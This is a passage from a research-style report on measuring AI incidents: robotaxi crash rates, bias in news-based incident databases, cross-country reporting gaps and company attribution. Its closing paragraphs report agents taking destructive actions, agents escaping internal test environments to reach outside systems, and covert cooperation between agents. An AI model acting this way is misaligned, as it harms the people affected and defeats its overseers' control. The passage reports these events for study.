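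California's rules also cover some events that aren't crashes. Since July 2026, police there have been able to issue a notice when a self-driving car appears to break a traffic law. If a robotaxi in California passed a stopped school bus, as one did in Austin, the incident could enter the state's records. The federal order would not cover it because the car hit nothing. The rules may change, because the California Teamsters, a labour union, have promised to challenge them in court, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

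### How well do news-based records match official ones?

California's older reports can be used to check a news-based database against an official register. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues examined the 75 self-driving incidents in the AIID from July 2014 to February 2025, which had 565 reports in total. They compared the monthly numbers with the collisions that companies had reported to the DMV.

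The AIID recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The two counts were only weakly correlated (r = 0.123), so the news-based AIID count accounted for only about 1.5% of the month-to-month variation in official collisions.

Abraham and colleagues tried to correct the AIID data for three distortions:

- **Delay.** On average, 170 days passed between an event and a report. They used a method from disease surveillance called nowcasting, which estimates how many recent events have yet to appear. Delay doesn't seem to be the main problem, though. Even when they shifted one series by up to six months, the correlation never rose above 0.199, which was not statistically significant.
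- **Exposure.** They divided incidents by the miles reported to the DMV, which were available only from December 2020 to November 2024.
- **Attention.** They made no statistical correction for cars, because they judged that bursts of news coverage after a fatal crash were too brief to bias the series.

The incident count was flat, but the number of incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 each month. Abraham and colleagues take this to suggest that growth in driving, not rising danger, explains the number of incidents. The evidence for the fall is weak, since chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong more than a quarter of the time (p = 0.274).

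They also don't discuss a possible mismatch between the mileage and the crashes. If the mileage came from the DMV's annual reports, it left out commercial driving, while journalists cover crashes by both commercial and test cars. Test mileage can also fall while total driving rises. It dropped from over 9 million miles to about 4.5 million in the year to November 2024, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). An analyst who divides by test miles alone could therefore see the rate rise when a company has only moved its cars from testing into commercial service.

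An algorithm then found five dates when the pattern of DMV collisions changed, but only two of them, February 2021 and November 2024, also appeared in the AIID data. The other three changes, in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023, probably reflect the pandemic and the rise and fall of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, similar to those of an epidemic, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The phases based on AIID and DMV data matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

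Some of this disagreement was inevitable, because the AIID incidents include a few from outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, while the DMV's reports include bumps too minor for newspapers to mention. The study also gives the overlap between the series as 85 months, but its stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The results show that the number of incidents in the news isn't a substitute for the number of crashes, even within one state, but they don't show that the press misses serious crashes in California.

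#### Why the study turned to expert judgement

Because the statistical method failed this test, Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know the industry should interpret the data. They tried this themselves without using the DMV's records. They kept only the California incidents that didn't involve Tesla and read the reports for signs that the number of cars on the road had changed. They identified three: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion by June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after a crash in October 2023. By their account, these included two of the most important turning points in the DMV data.

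This is a weak test of expert judgement, because anyone who follows the industry knows that Cruise withdrew in 2023. A fairer test would give the reports to a panel that didn't know this. The reasoning also assumes that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so any rise in incidents comes from more driving. That may well be right, but an analyst who assumes it can't use the result to find out whether the cars became more dangerous. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they identified changes in deployment rather than in the underlying risk.

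Incident rates are harder to estimate for deepfakes, the study's other example, because nobody records exposure. In place of miles driven, the researchers used the number of "stars", a kind of public bookmark, that programmers had given to eight deepfake tools on GitHub. After adjusting for stars and Google searches, they dated the rise in deepfake incidents to March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. But a tool's popularity doesn't show how many deepfakes it produces, so the result is not a true rate like crashes per mile.

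### Crashes per million miles

Waymo publishes the most useful figures for calculating an incident rate. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver across Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo says they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over that distance, a reduction of 82%. Waymo's crash count includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

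If 841 is 82% of the crashes expected from human drivers, the expected number is about 1,026, which leaves about 185 for Waymo. Dividing both numbers by 271 million miles, the total mileage in the five areas, gives the rates in the first row of the table. The other rows use the same method.

| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
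| Any injury | about 185 | 0.68 | 3.8 |
| Airbag deployment | about 78 | 0.29 | 1.6 |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The same figures show how a group can have more crashes but a lower crash rate. Average human drivers covering 27 million miles, a tenth of Waymo's distance, would have about 100 crashes with injuries. Waymo has had almost twice as many, but its rate per mile is less than a fifth of theirs.

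Comparing two self-driving companies would be better, but the public figures don't allow it. For example, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a smaller operator in Texas, in May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes, one of which caused a minor injury, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. All 16 cars had a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Waymo has had about 185 times as many crashes with injuries, but Avride's rate would still be higher if it had driven less than about 1.5 million miles. Avride says it now has fewer incidents per mile, but nobody outside the company can calculate the rate without knowing the mileage. Even with the mileage, one injury would be too few to give a reliable rate.

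The human benchmark has several weaknesses. Waymo constructs it and has a stake in the result. Waymo says an earlier version of the page based the benchmark on surface streets, so it may not suit a fleet that also uses motorways. Quartz (2026) points out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a careful, sober driver.

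At least one weakness in the comparison works against Waymo. People often don't report minor collisions to the police, while Waymo is legally required to report most of its own. This could make the human rate for minor crashes look too low.

An independent study also found a lower rate, though by a smaller margin. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by people in the same places and years. Among crashes that drivers must report to the police, Waymo had 68% fewer per mile, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). This figure and Waymo's 82% cover different types of crash and different periods, so they don't contradict each other.

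In Austin, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers. This could be chance, because Austin accounts for only 21 million of Waymo's 271 million miles even now and must have accounted for far fewer by 2024. It could also mean that the cars performed less well on Austin's roads, which an average across four cities can't rule out.

### Equal miles are not equal exposure

Two companies' crash rates may not be comparable even when both have driven the same distance and their crash and mileage counts are accurate. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that data collected for regulators often can't support claims about which system is safer.

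The main difficulty is that some miles are harder to drive safely than others. Each company approves its cars for certain roads, areas, speeds and weather conditions, which together are called the operational design domain. A million miles on wide, dry suburban roads offer fewer opportunities for a crash than a million miles in dense traffic and fog.

The effect can be large. Suppose two equally safe companies each have one injury crash per million miles on easy roads and four per million on hard roads.

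| Invented example | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles on easy roads | 9 million | 1 million |
| Miles on hard roads | 1 million | 9 million |
| Injury crashes | 13 | 37 |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.3 | 3.7 |

Company B looks almost three times as dangerous, although its cars are as safe as A's on any given road. Even if B made its cars 25% safer on every road, its rate would still be more than twice A's. An analyst can correct this by comparing the companies on each type of road, but only if both miles and crashes are broken down by road type. The federal form records whether a car was operating within its approved conditions at the time of a crash. That isn't enough to calculate a rate for each type of road without matching data on the miles driven safely.

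Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they detect and in what they count. Lin and colleagues point out that a company usually has the best data on its own cars but is also the least independent source, though they don't conclude that company studies are worthless. They want every comparison to state in advance which outcome it measures, over what exposure, under what conditions, and against whom.

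Analysts can compare severe harm by counting only deaths, but Lin and colleagues note that deaths are so rare that measuring their rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

A rough calculation shows why. Assume that human drivers have one death per 100 million miles, which is slightly below the American average. Over 300 million miles, one would expect three deaths. A self-driving fleet that was exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have about a 5% chance of getting through that distance without any:

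**chance of no deaths = e^(−expected deaths) = e^(−3) ≈ 0.05**

A fleet needs to drive about 300 million miles without a death before an analyst can say, with the usual 95% confidence, that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Waymo's 271 million miles are close to that distance, but any death along the way would raise the requirement. Clearly distinguishing a 20% lower death rate from chance would take roughly 8 billion miles.

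Serious injuries are common enough to show a difference sooner. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, but it had about three. Luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large, although an unsuitable benchmark could explain part of it.

### Can the rates be compared between countries?

The rates above and the reporting systems that Lin and colleagues examine are all American. They don't include the crash counts or mileage needed to calculate a rate for China, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan or the United Arab Emirates, though authorities and companies in those countries may publish their own data. The American data therefore can't support an international ranking of self-driving safety, and it would be wrong to treat the missing rates as zero.

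For now, even data on the best-measured type of AI incident can't show whether leading AI countries have higher incident rates. A comparison would need the same definition of a crash in each country. Under the American order, a company must report a crash with more than $1,000 of damage even if another driver ran into its car. If another country recorded only crashes with injuries, its rate would look lower for that reason alone. The comparison would also have to separate cars with a safety driver from those without one, since a human who takes over in time can prevent a crash that the software would have caused.

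Human driving also varies between countries. British roads have far fewer deaths per mile than American ones, so a robotaxi with half the death rate of American drivers might do no better than British drivers. It would therefore be more informative to divide each fleet's crash rate by that of human drivers on the same roads, then compare the ratios across countries. The ratios would show whether the technology had made travel safer in each place, though the crash rates would still be needed to see how much danger remained.

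## How far do the press, language and government decide what is recorded?

Crash rates for American robotaxis are fairly reliable because companies must report crashes by law. For most other AI harms, the public record depends on whether a journalist, a court, a campaign group or a company reveals them, and all of these work differently in China. The United States has about 20 times as many recorded incidents per AI user as China. Unequal recording alone could produce a gap that large, since the number of reports per person about data breaches and about medicines differs even more between countries with similar rules.

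### Why American harms are easier to record

American news outlets can publish stories that embarrass the government or a large company. In China the ruling party controls the news media, and censors can remove articles and social media posts. This control lowers China's count of recorded incidents, especially for harms done by the state. The OECD has an entry on Chinese police using surveillance technology against Uyghurs because the Associated Press, an American news agency, investigated it. Censorship probably also changes the mix of Chinese incidents recorded, since a story about voice-cloning fraud threatens nobody in power and is more likely to stay online.

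Chinese rules can also take evidence out of public view. Companies that offer deepfake services must delete illegal or harmful content, keep records and report the incident to the internet regulator, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). The authorities have a record of the harm, but journalists may be unable to find the deleted content.

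Language also lowers China's count, probably more in the AIID than in the AIM, because the AIID relies on English-language news. But language can't be the only reason for low counts, because India has a large English-language press and even fewer recorded incidents per AI user than China.

Lawsuits create records even when they fail. In the United States a complaint is normally a public document, and a judge can order a company to hand over internal emails. Lawsuits therefore tend to raise the American incident count relative to China's. They can also hide harms, since American companies often settle on condition that the other side keeps quiet.

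Reports of drug side effects offer some evidence of how much lawyers can add to a record. Dhakal (2025), in *Global Reporting Patterns of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions*, studied the reports that countries sent to the World Health Organization (WHO) between 2010 and 2022. In the most developed countries, lawyers filed nearly 460,000 reports, or 2.7% of those with a known author. In the group that includes China, they filed 0.1%, though most of that group's reports don't identify who filed them.

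Campaign groups look for harms that the victims may not have noticed. Since 2021, privacy groups in Europe have filed complaints against Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. Regulators in several countries have penalised it, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). In October 2025, the group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Independent groups in China work under much tighter government control, so a Chinese company is less likely to face a public campaign like this at home. If an analyst counts incidents by the developer's country, the incidents that European campaigners publicise can also add to the American total.

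### What companies disclose

A company often knows about a harm before anyone else does. The American Security Project, a national security think tank in Washington, reviewed 30 American and Chinese AI companies for *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025). By December 2025, 60% of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones had published detailed information on new risks involving their products or customers.

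A company gets credit only for information that is public and detailed, which is a narrower test than the headline result suggests. The review's summary doesn't define "detailed" or list the companies. If half of the 30 were American, 60% would be nine companies, so reclassifying two or three would change the figure considerably. The review covers risks and threats as well as harms, so a company could qualify by warning about an attack that never happened.

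The think tank isn't neutral about the result, because it published the review as part of a project that argues that "the open world – led by the U.S." must win the AI race. That is a reason to check the finding, but not to dismiss it. One sufficiently detailed report from a Chinese company would disprove the finding of zero. Such a report would most likely be in Chinese, since a company with mostly Chinese customers has little reason to publish in English, but the summary doesn't mention a search of Chinese-language sources.

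Even if the zero is right, Chinese companies may still report incidents to the government. The Future of Life Institute points out that, under Chinese rules from August 2023, a company must promptly inform the authorities if it finds illegal content or misuse of its generative AI. Editors of the AIID and the AIM can't use such a report unless somebody makes it public. When an American company publishes a report on misuse, by contrast, journalists can write about it and database editors can cite it. Mengesha and colleagues also relied on OpenAI's figures to estimate the number of harmful chatbot conversations.

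Company disclosure therefore raises the American incident count relative to China's, but disclosure doesn't measure safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to an American company (xAI), a Chinese one (DeepSeek) and a European one (Mistral), and concluded that the problem of inadequate safety is global rather than regional.

### Do capable governments keep failures quiet?

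Even without censorship, an efficient administration might keep AI failures out of the record by dealing with them internally before they reach the press. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compares this to imperial China, where officials could hold the real power by controlling which documents reached the emperor. In Niu's account, software that sorts files, drafts decisions and handles complaints could have a similar effect today. It would deal with mistakes that the public would have seen under a less efficient bureaucracy.

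To test this, Niu used data on ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. The main test compared whether the AIID had any incident for a country in a given year with the country's score the year before on the United Nations' Online Service Index, which rates government online services from 0 to 1. The models include country fixed effects, so they compare each country only with itself in other years, and lasting differences between countries, such as language or press law, can't produce the result. The models also allow for a steady trend over time.

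| What the model predicts | Coefficient | Standard error | Observations | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any incident recorded (linear model) | −1.004 | 0.498 | 80 | 10 |
| Any incident recorded (logistic model) | −6.337 | 3.190 | 48 | 6 |
| Incidents per million people (logarithm) | −0.018 | 0.124 | 80 | 10 |

The first coefficient describes a rise across the whole index, from the worst possible online services to the best, which no country achieves in eight years. A more realistic rise of 0.1 is associated with about a 10 percentage point lower chance of having any recorded incident, for example 60% instead of 70%. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only ten countries. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21 points lower to about 1 point higher, so it just includes no effect.

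The logistic model's result is similar, though in different units. The same rise of 0.1 roughly halves the odds of a recorded incident (e^−0.63 ≈ 0.53). But the model can use only countries where whether an incident was recorded varied from year to year. That leaves six of the ten, because the other four had an incident recorded either every year or never. If the United States is one of the ten, it is almost certainly excluded, because the AIID has American incidents for every year in the study. The result would then not cover the country with the most records.

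Better online services had no clear link with incidents per head. Niu takes this to mean that they affect whether any failures become public, but not how many do so after that. The model doesn't support that distinction, because it uses all 80 observations, including years with no recorded incidents, although Niu describes it as covering only cases where an incident was recorded.

The data have other weaknesses. The UN publishes its index every two years, so about half of the yearly scores must be estimates or repeats. The 80 observations therefore contain less information than they seem to. An appendix labels the outcome "AIID Mentions", which suggests Niu searched the entries for country names. That method misses many American incidents.

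It is also unclear why the mechanism would affect most incidents in the AIID. An efficient tax office can resolve its own software errors quietly, but it has little influence over whether a newspaper reports a robotaxi crash or a celebrity deepfake. A fairer test would look only at incidents involving government AI.

Countries with better administration may have fewer recorded incidents simply because they had fewer failures. Niu accepts that the data can't rule this out, because a government that prevents failures and one that hides them both leave an empty record. Niu's reply relies on two scandals in countries with highly rated digital services. In Australia, an automated system known as Robodebt raised debts against welfare recipients, who had to prove it wrong. In the Netherlands, rigid enforcement of childcare benefit rules harmed families for years before the government corrected it.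 These cases show that serious harm can build up without being recorded, but not how often this happens, because Niu chose cases that had gone wrong.

In a supplementary analysis, Niu found that countries with "coordinated" economies were about 30 percentage points less likely to have a recorded incident in a given year than "liberal" ones of similar population, wealth and urbanisation. Political economists usually count Germany and Japan as coordinated, while the liberal group is almost entirely English-speaking. The difference could therefore reflect the AIID's reliance on English-language news, although the model can't separate the effect of language from that of other differences between the two groups.

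Niu's sample contains only democracies, so the study can't show how much China's government lowers the country's incident count. Even among the ten democracies, the link with online services is too uncertain to use for adjusting national totals.

### One law, very different numbers of reports

Data-breach notifications show more clearly how much reporting can vary, because European countries share the same basic rules. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that loses control of personal data generally has 72 hours to tell its national regulator. The UK kept almost the same law after leaving the EU. The table uses DLA Piper's figures for the year to 27 January 2026.

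| Country | Notifications per 100,000 people | Dutch rate ÷ country's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 223.8 | 1 |
| Denmark | 167.1 | 1.3 |
| Ireland | 112.9 | 2 |
| Germany | 41.0 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 15.5 | 14 |
| France | 13.7 | 16 |
| Belgium | 10.2 | 22 |
| Italy | 4.0 | 55 |
| Romania | 1.4 | 163 |

The Netherlands and Romania have similar populations, but the Dutch regulator received almost 40,000 notifications and the Romanian one about 250. Dutch organisations are very unlikely to lose data 163 times as often as Romanian ones. Belgium is a better comparison because it borders the Netherlands and has a similar standard of living, yet the Dutch rate is 22 times the Belgian one.

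Part of the variation is probably real, because a country that does more of its business online has more data to lose, and Ireland hosts the European headquarters of many large technology companies. Several figures, including those for the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany and Italy, are also full-year estimates that DLA Piper projected from older or partial data. But the pattern was similar in January 2020, when an earlier DLA Piper survey found the highest rate per person in the Netherlands, with Ireland and Denmark also near the top.

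The gaps between countries in recorded AI incidents are no larger than the gaps in breach notifications. The United States has nearly three times as many recorded AI incidents per user as the United Kingdom, and Germany has three times as many breach notifications per person as France. The 20-fold gap in AI incidents between the United States and China is about the same as the gap in breach notifications between the Netherlands and Belgium, which have the same law, a free press and a common language. Differences in recording could therefore explain the whole gap in AI incidents, though this comparison doesn't show that they do.

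As with American crash reports, a change in the rules can raise or lower the number of reports even if the harm stays the same. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring organisations to notify regulators only about breaches that pose a high risk to people, and giving them 96 hours to do so.

### Side effects of medicines

The WHO's database of suspected side effects of medicines, VigiBase, has existed since 1968. More than 160 countries contribute to it, and it held 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026). Most reports come from doctors, pharmacists and patients.

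Dhakal found that more developed countries send more reports per person. A measure that combines life expectancy, schooling and income, adjusted for inequality, accounted for 46% of the variation between countries. Earlier research that Dhakal cites found 0 to 21 reports per million people a year in low-income countries and 3 to 613 in high-income ones, where the highest rate was about 200 times the lowest.

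Researchers can compare reports of reactions to iopromide, a contrast agent that doctors inject before some X-ray scans, with something close to a true rate. In four studies that recorded reactions in a standard way, 0.62% of patients had an allergic-type reaction. In the manufacturer's safety records, which rely mostly on people choosing to report, the figure was 0.015%, according to *Does the risk of hypersensitivity reactions to iopromide differ by sex*. This suggests that the records captured about one in 41 reactions, and that a reporting system can miss the great majority of cases even when a professional is present. The ratio is only a rough estimate because the two sources differ in design.

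According to GMT8 Press (2026), China received over 2.7 million reports of drug side effects in 2025, which suggests that it is not simply bad at recording harm. The other figures below come from Medsafe's *Adverse reaction reporting in New Zealand* (2025), the Egyptian Drug Authority, and *Statistics of adverse drug reaction reports* from Latvia's State Agency of Medicines. The rates use rounded populations.

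| Country | Year | Reports | Reports per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2025 | over 2.7 million | about 1,900 |
| New Zealand | 2024 | 4,585 | about 860 |
| Egypt | 2025 | 51,285 | about 450 |
| Latvia | 2025 | 477 | about 260 |

China's rate is more than twice New Zealand's and about seven times Latvia's, though the countries may not count in exactly the same way. A government that censors the press can evidently still collect many reports when it wants them. Chinese drug companies seem to report too little. Hu (2025), in *Takeaways from the National Annual Reports on Adverse Drug Reaction Monitoring (2020-2024)*, concluded that they need to take a bigger part in reporting.

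Most of these Chinese reports can't have reached VigiBase. It gained roughly 3.4 million reports a year worldwide between 2021 and 2025, and only about a fifth of its reports come from the Western Pacific region, which includes Japan and Australia as well as China. An analyst who used VigiBase alone would badly underestimate how much China records. The same could be true of AI incidents if Chinese regulators hold reports that never reach the AIID or the AIM.

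The Netherlands has the highest rate of breach notifications in Europe, but it was slow to recognise the childcare benefits scandal. Even within one country, the chance that a harm is recorded varies with the kind of harm. It depends on who is supposed to notice the harm and whether they have a reason to report it.

Unequal recording can also distort how severe incidents appear. In Dhakal's study, 5.3% of reports from the most developed countries involved a death, compared with 1.5% in the group that includes China. Dhakal warns that this difference may reflect how countries fill in the forms. In earlier research, Japan appeared to have fewer deaths, but when the researchers checked other parts of the reports, they found a rate similar to other countries'.

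### Why more reports can mean better safety

The Egyptian Drug Authority treats a rise in reports as a goal, because more reports help it find dangerous medicines early. When a British MP asked how the UK's system compared with other countries', the government answered that the UK was the third-largest contributor to VigiBase and among the highest per person, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*. A similar ranking for AI incidents would more likely lead to headlines about dangerous technology.

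Recording more cases can make a country safer, even if it looks worse at first. Suppose a new drug causes liver damage in one patient in 10,000, and a million people take it in each of two countries. Each country has about 100 cases. If the first records 2% of them and the second 20%, the first has two reports and the second has 20. Panajotovikj and Mestres count a possible side effect as a warning signal only if it has at least five reports and is reported unusually often with that drug. The first country would not reach that threshold. The second could investigate and restrict the drug, and would then have fewer injuries in later years.

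More reports don't always help, though. EU regulators have received so many breach notifications that they want to focus on the serious ones, according to DLA Piper. The quality of reports can also suffer. Dhakal found that 82% of reports from the most developed countries were poorly completed, compared with 44% from the least developed.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

Researchers who have two incomplete lists of the same kind of event can sometimes estimate how many events are missing from both. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has marks. In its simplest form:

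**estimated total = (events on list A × events on list B) ÷ events on both lists**

Suppose list A has 60 harms, list B has 40, and 20 are on both. List A therefore contains half of the harms on list B. If list B is a fair sample, list A should contain about half of all harms, so the total would be about 120. The two lists together include 80 different harms, so about 40 are missing from both.

The calculation works only if being on one list doesn't affect a harm's chance of being on the other, and if all harms are roughly equally likely to get onto a given list. The analyst also has to match entries correctly between the lists, which would be difficult with the AIM and the AIID because they group events differently.

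Two databases that rely on the same news don't meet the first two conditions, because a harm that makes headlines is likely to be on both lists, while one the press never covers has almost no chance of being on either. In the invented example below, the United States and China have the same number of harms, but the news outlets that both databases use cover far more of the American ones. List A picks up half of the harms in the news, and list B 40%.

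| Invented example | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that happen | 200 | 200 |
| Harms in the news | 100 | 10 |
| On list A | 50 | 5 |
| On list B | 40 | 4 |
| On both lists | 20 | 2 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 10 |

The formula correctly estimates the number of harms in the news but misses all the others. Its estimate for the United States is ten times its estimate for China, although the true totals are equal. In practice the estimates would probably be even lower, because the biggest stories are the most likely to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap.

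Medicine has the same problem on a large scale. Panajotovikj and Mestres found, after removing duplicates, that VigiBase contains about 55% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's database. VigiBase collects reports from national systems, so many of its American reports are copies, and the overlap doesn't mean that two independent systems discovered the same cases.

A better pair of lists would come from different sources, such as news stories and either hospital records or the crash reports that companies must file. Serious cases would still be more likely to appear on both lists, but an analyst could reduce that bias by estimating minor and severe harm separately. For China, the reports that AI companies send to the authorities could serve as the second list, if the authorities released them.

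## Do frontier developers have more incidents than other companies?

Alphabet and OpenAI have more recorded incidents in the public databases than any other company. Meta, Tesla, Amazon and TikTok also rank near the top. All four have a very large number of customers, but not all of them lead in general-purpose AI. No published figures show whether frontier developers' systems do more harm per use than other companies' do.

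### Recorded incidents by company

OpenAI (14%) and Meta (10%) have the largest shares in the MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies incidents from the AIID. These percentages are based only on incidents since 2015 whose alleged developer was among the ten that appear most often. The developer is unknown for almost half of all incidents.

"Unknown" is probably one of the ten. Otherwise, ten real companies would account for every incident in the subset. With OpenAI at 14% and Meta second at 10%, the other eight would have to average 9.5% each, and such an even spread is very unlikely. If about half of the incidents in the subset have an unknown developer, OpenAI accounts for roughly 28% of those that name one.

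*Whose Risks Count?* uses a larger sample. It merges the AIID, AIAAIC and the AIM into 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. The study checks whether companies had warned investors about such risks, so it includes only incidents involving a company that files reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. That requirement excluded 6,771 incidents, and another 329 were dropped because the company had no suitable filing before or after the event, which left 1,901.

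Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents, an average of about 290 each, compared with about three each for the other 140 companies. This breakdown leaves out OpenAI because it doesn't file with the SEC. OpenAI ranks behind Alphabet but ahead of every other company that files, a ranking that apparently comes from the wider set of 9,001 incidents. Among companies that don't file, TikTok, Anthropic and X come next after OpenAI.

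The two sources also attribute incidents to companies differently. The MIT tracker counts incidents by the developer of the AI system. *Whose Risks Count?* identifies the organisation that provided or deployed the system, and gives precedence to the deployer in its company totals. If several companies deployed the system, they share the incident equally. Private individuals and hackers never count as deployers. The table applies the two rules to four kinds of event.

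| Event | Counting by developer | Counting by deployer, then provider |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer's chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, misleads a customer | OpenAI | The insurer |
| A deepfake scam advertisement runs on Facebook | The maker of the deepfake tool, usually unknown | Meta |
| A man forges documents with ChatGPT | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Hackers trick Meta's support chatbot into handing over Instagram accounts | Meta | Meta |

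Cases like the insurer's chatbot matter most for frontier developers, because many other companies build products on their models. In one test, *Whose Risks Count?* also counted companies that supplied the underlying model or another component, which added only 53 incidents. But the test covered only companies that file with the SEC, so it left out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are probably used in a great many products. News stories about a bad chatbot also often don't mention which model it runs on.

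### Fame and user numbers

OpenAI was already a frontier developer in 2020, when it released the language model GPT-3, but relatively few people used its products. According to the MIT Risk Repository, OpenAI's incidents rose sharply in 2023, after ChatGPT reached the public. As with the AIM's worldwide totals, the timing suggests that wider use explains the rise better than technical leadership does, although OpenAI's models also improved in 2023 and journalists wrote much more about them.

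The same explanation fits the other companies with high counts. Amazon has 150 incidents in the SEC sample and Apple has 72, although Apple has never led in general-purpose AI. Both companies use AI in products and workplaces that affect very large numbers of people. Alphabet's total even includes changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

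Anthropic's high rank is harder to explain by number of users, since Claude has far fewer than ChatGPT. Anthropic might have a higher rate of harm. It might also attract more coverage per user, or add to its own count by publishing its findings about misuse. The totals alone don't show which of these explanations apply.

Journalists are more likely to cover an incident, and to name the company involved, if the company is famous. Readers who have heard of ChatGPT will probably find its mistakes more interesting than the same mistakes by an obscure competitor. *Whose Risks Count?* warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents, so almost all of the count depends on outsiders noticing incidents.

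Misuse has the biggest gap in attribution. Of the 3,828 incidents that *Whose Risks Count?* attributes to malicious people, 1,706 have no named provider or deployer. A family that loses money to a voice-cloning scam usually can't find out which software cloned the voice. If most of these cases involved small developers' tools, frontier developers' true share of incidents is lower than their share of the identified ones, but it could be just as high if the criminals mostly used well-known products.

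### Misuse, malfunction and poor deployment

How likely frontier developers are to cause an incident depends partly on the type of incident. In misuse, somebody deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. In a malfunction, the system makes an error. In poor deployment, an organisation uses a system for a task it isn't suited to, or the people who should check its output don't.

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a CSET analysis, Hoffmann (2025) sorted a random sample of 200 incidents from the AIID and found that AI failures contributed to 89, the largest group. In another 48, somebody intended the harm, but Hoffmann couldn't tell whether they had misused an ordinary model or built one to cause harm, as the makers of "nudify" apps do. Most of the 200 incidents were unintentional.

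Misuse is more prominent when the sample contains only generative AI. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 such incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC. Malicious use, largely deepfakes, was identified in 198 of them (40%). Development problems, such as false statements presented as fact, contributed to 118. Another 112 involved design choices, mostly the use of people's data without their consent. That doesn't fit any of the three groups. These numbers overlap because an incident can have several causes.

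Li and colleagues also found cases of poor deployment. In 23 incidents, people used AI for work that requires professional training and didn't check the result properly, as when lawyers gave courts invented citations. In 80 incidents, someone used AI without telling others, or where others expected a human to do the work.

In the larger and more recent sample of 9,001 incidents, misuse accounts for 43%, and the category for AI safety, failures and limitations accounts for only 13%. The 13% figure understates malfunctions because the study counts false information from chatbots separately. Even so, these results differ greatly from those in Hoffmann's sample. Differences between the databases and the spread of deepfakes since many of Hoffmann's incidents took place could partly explain the gap.

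A high share of misuse doesn't necessarily mean that frontier developers are responsible. Whenever Li and colleagues could identify the tool used to make non-consensual nude images, it ran on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. Anyone can download and modify such a model, so its developer can't withdraw it or see what people do with it. When an incident results from poor deployment, the responsible organisation is usually the employer, court or government agency that used the software, regardless of who made it.

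### How frontier work could raise or lower incidents

Frontier developers release abilities that nobody had before, and some people will use them to do harm. Hoffmann found that misuse incidents in the AIID involve general-purpose models more often than specialised ones, since a model that does many things well is useful to many kinds of criminal. Safeguards that stop a model from writing phishing messages will probably also block some honest requests, because the model can't determine why somebody wants an email written.

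Greater autonomy can also lead to more incidents. An agent with access to files can delete them before anyone has looked, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect unless someone follows it. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints users posted online about misbehaving agents, about 17% of which concern destructive actions. The complaints are unverified, and a language model sorted them into categories.

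Early release exposes users to faults that later versions may not have. Hoffmann reports that people found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions soon after its launch. A company that follows a year later can copy the fixes. Mengesha and colleagues' estimates for chatbot conversations about self-harm fit this pattern.

Frontier developers can also cause harm before releasing anything, because they test systems more capable than any the public can use. Companies that only buy AI from others don't run such tests. In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic left internal test environments and reached other companies' systems. Both developers disclosed this, and *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes what happened.

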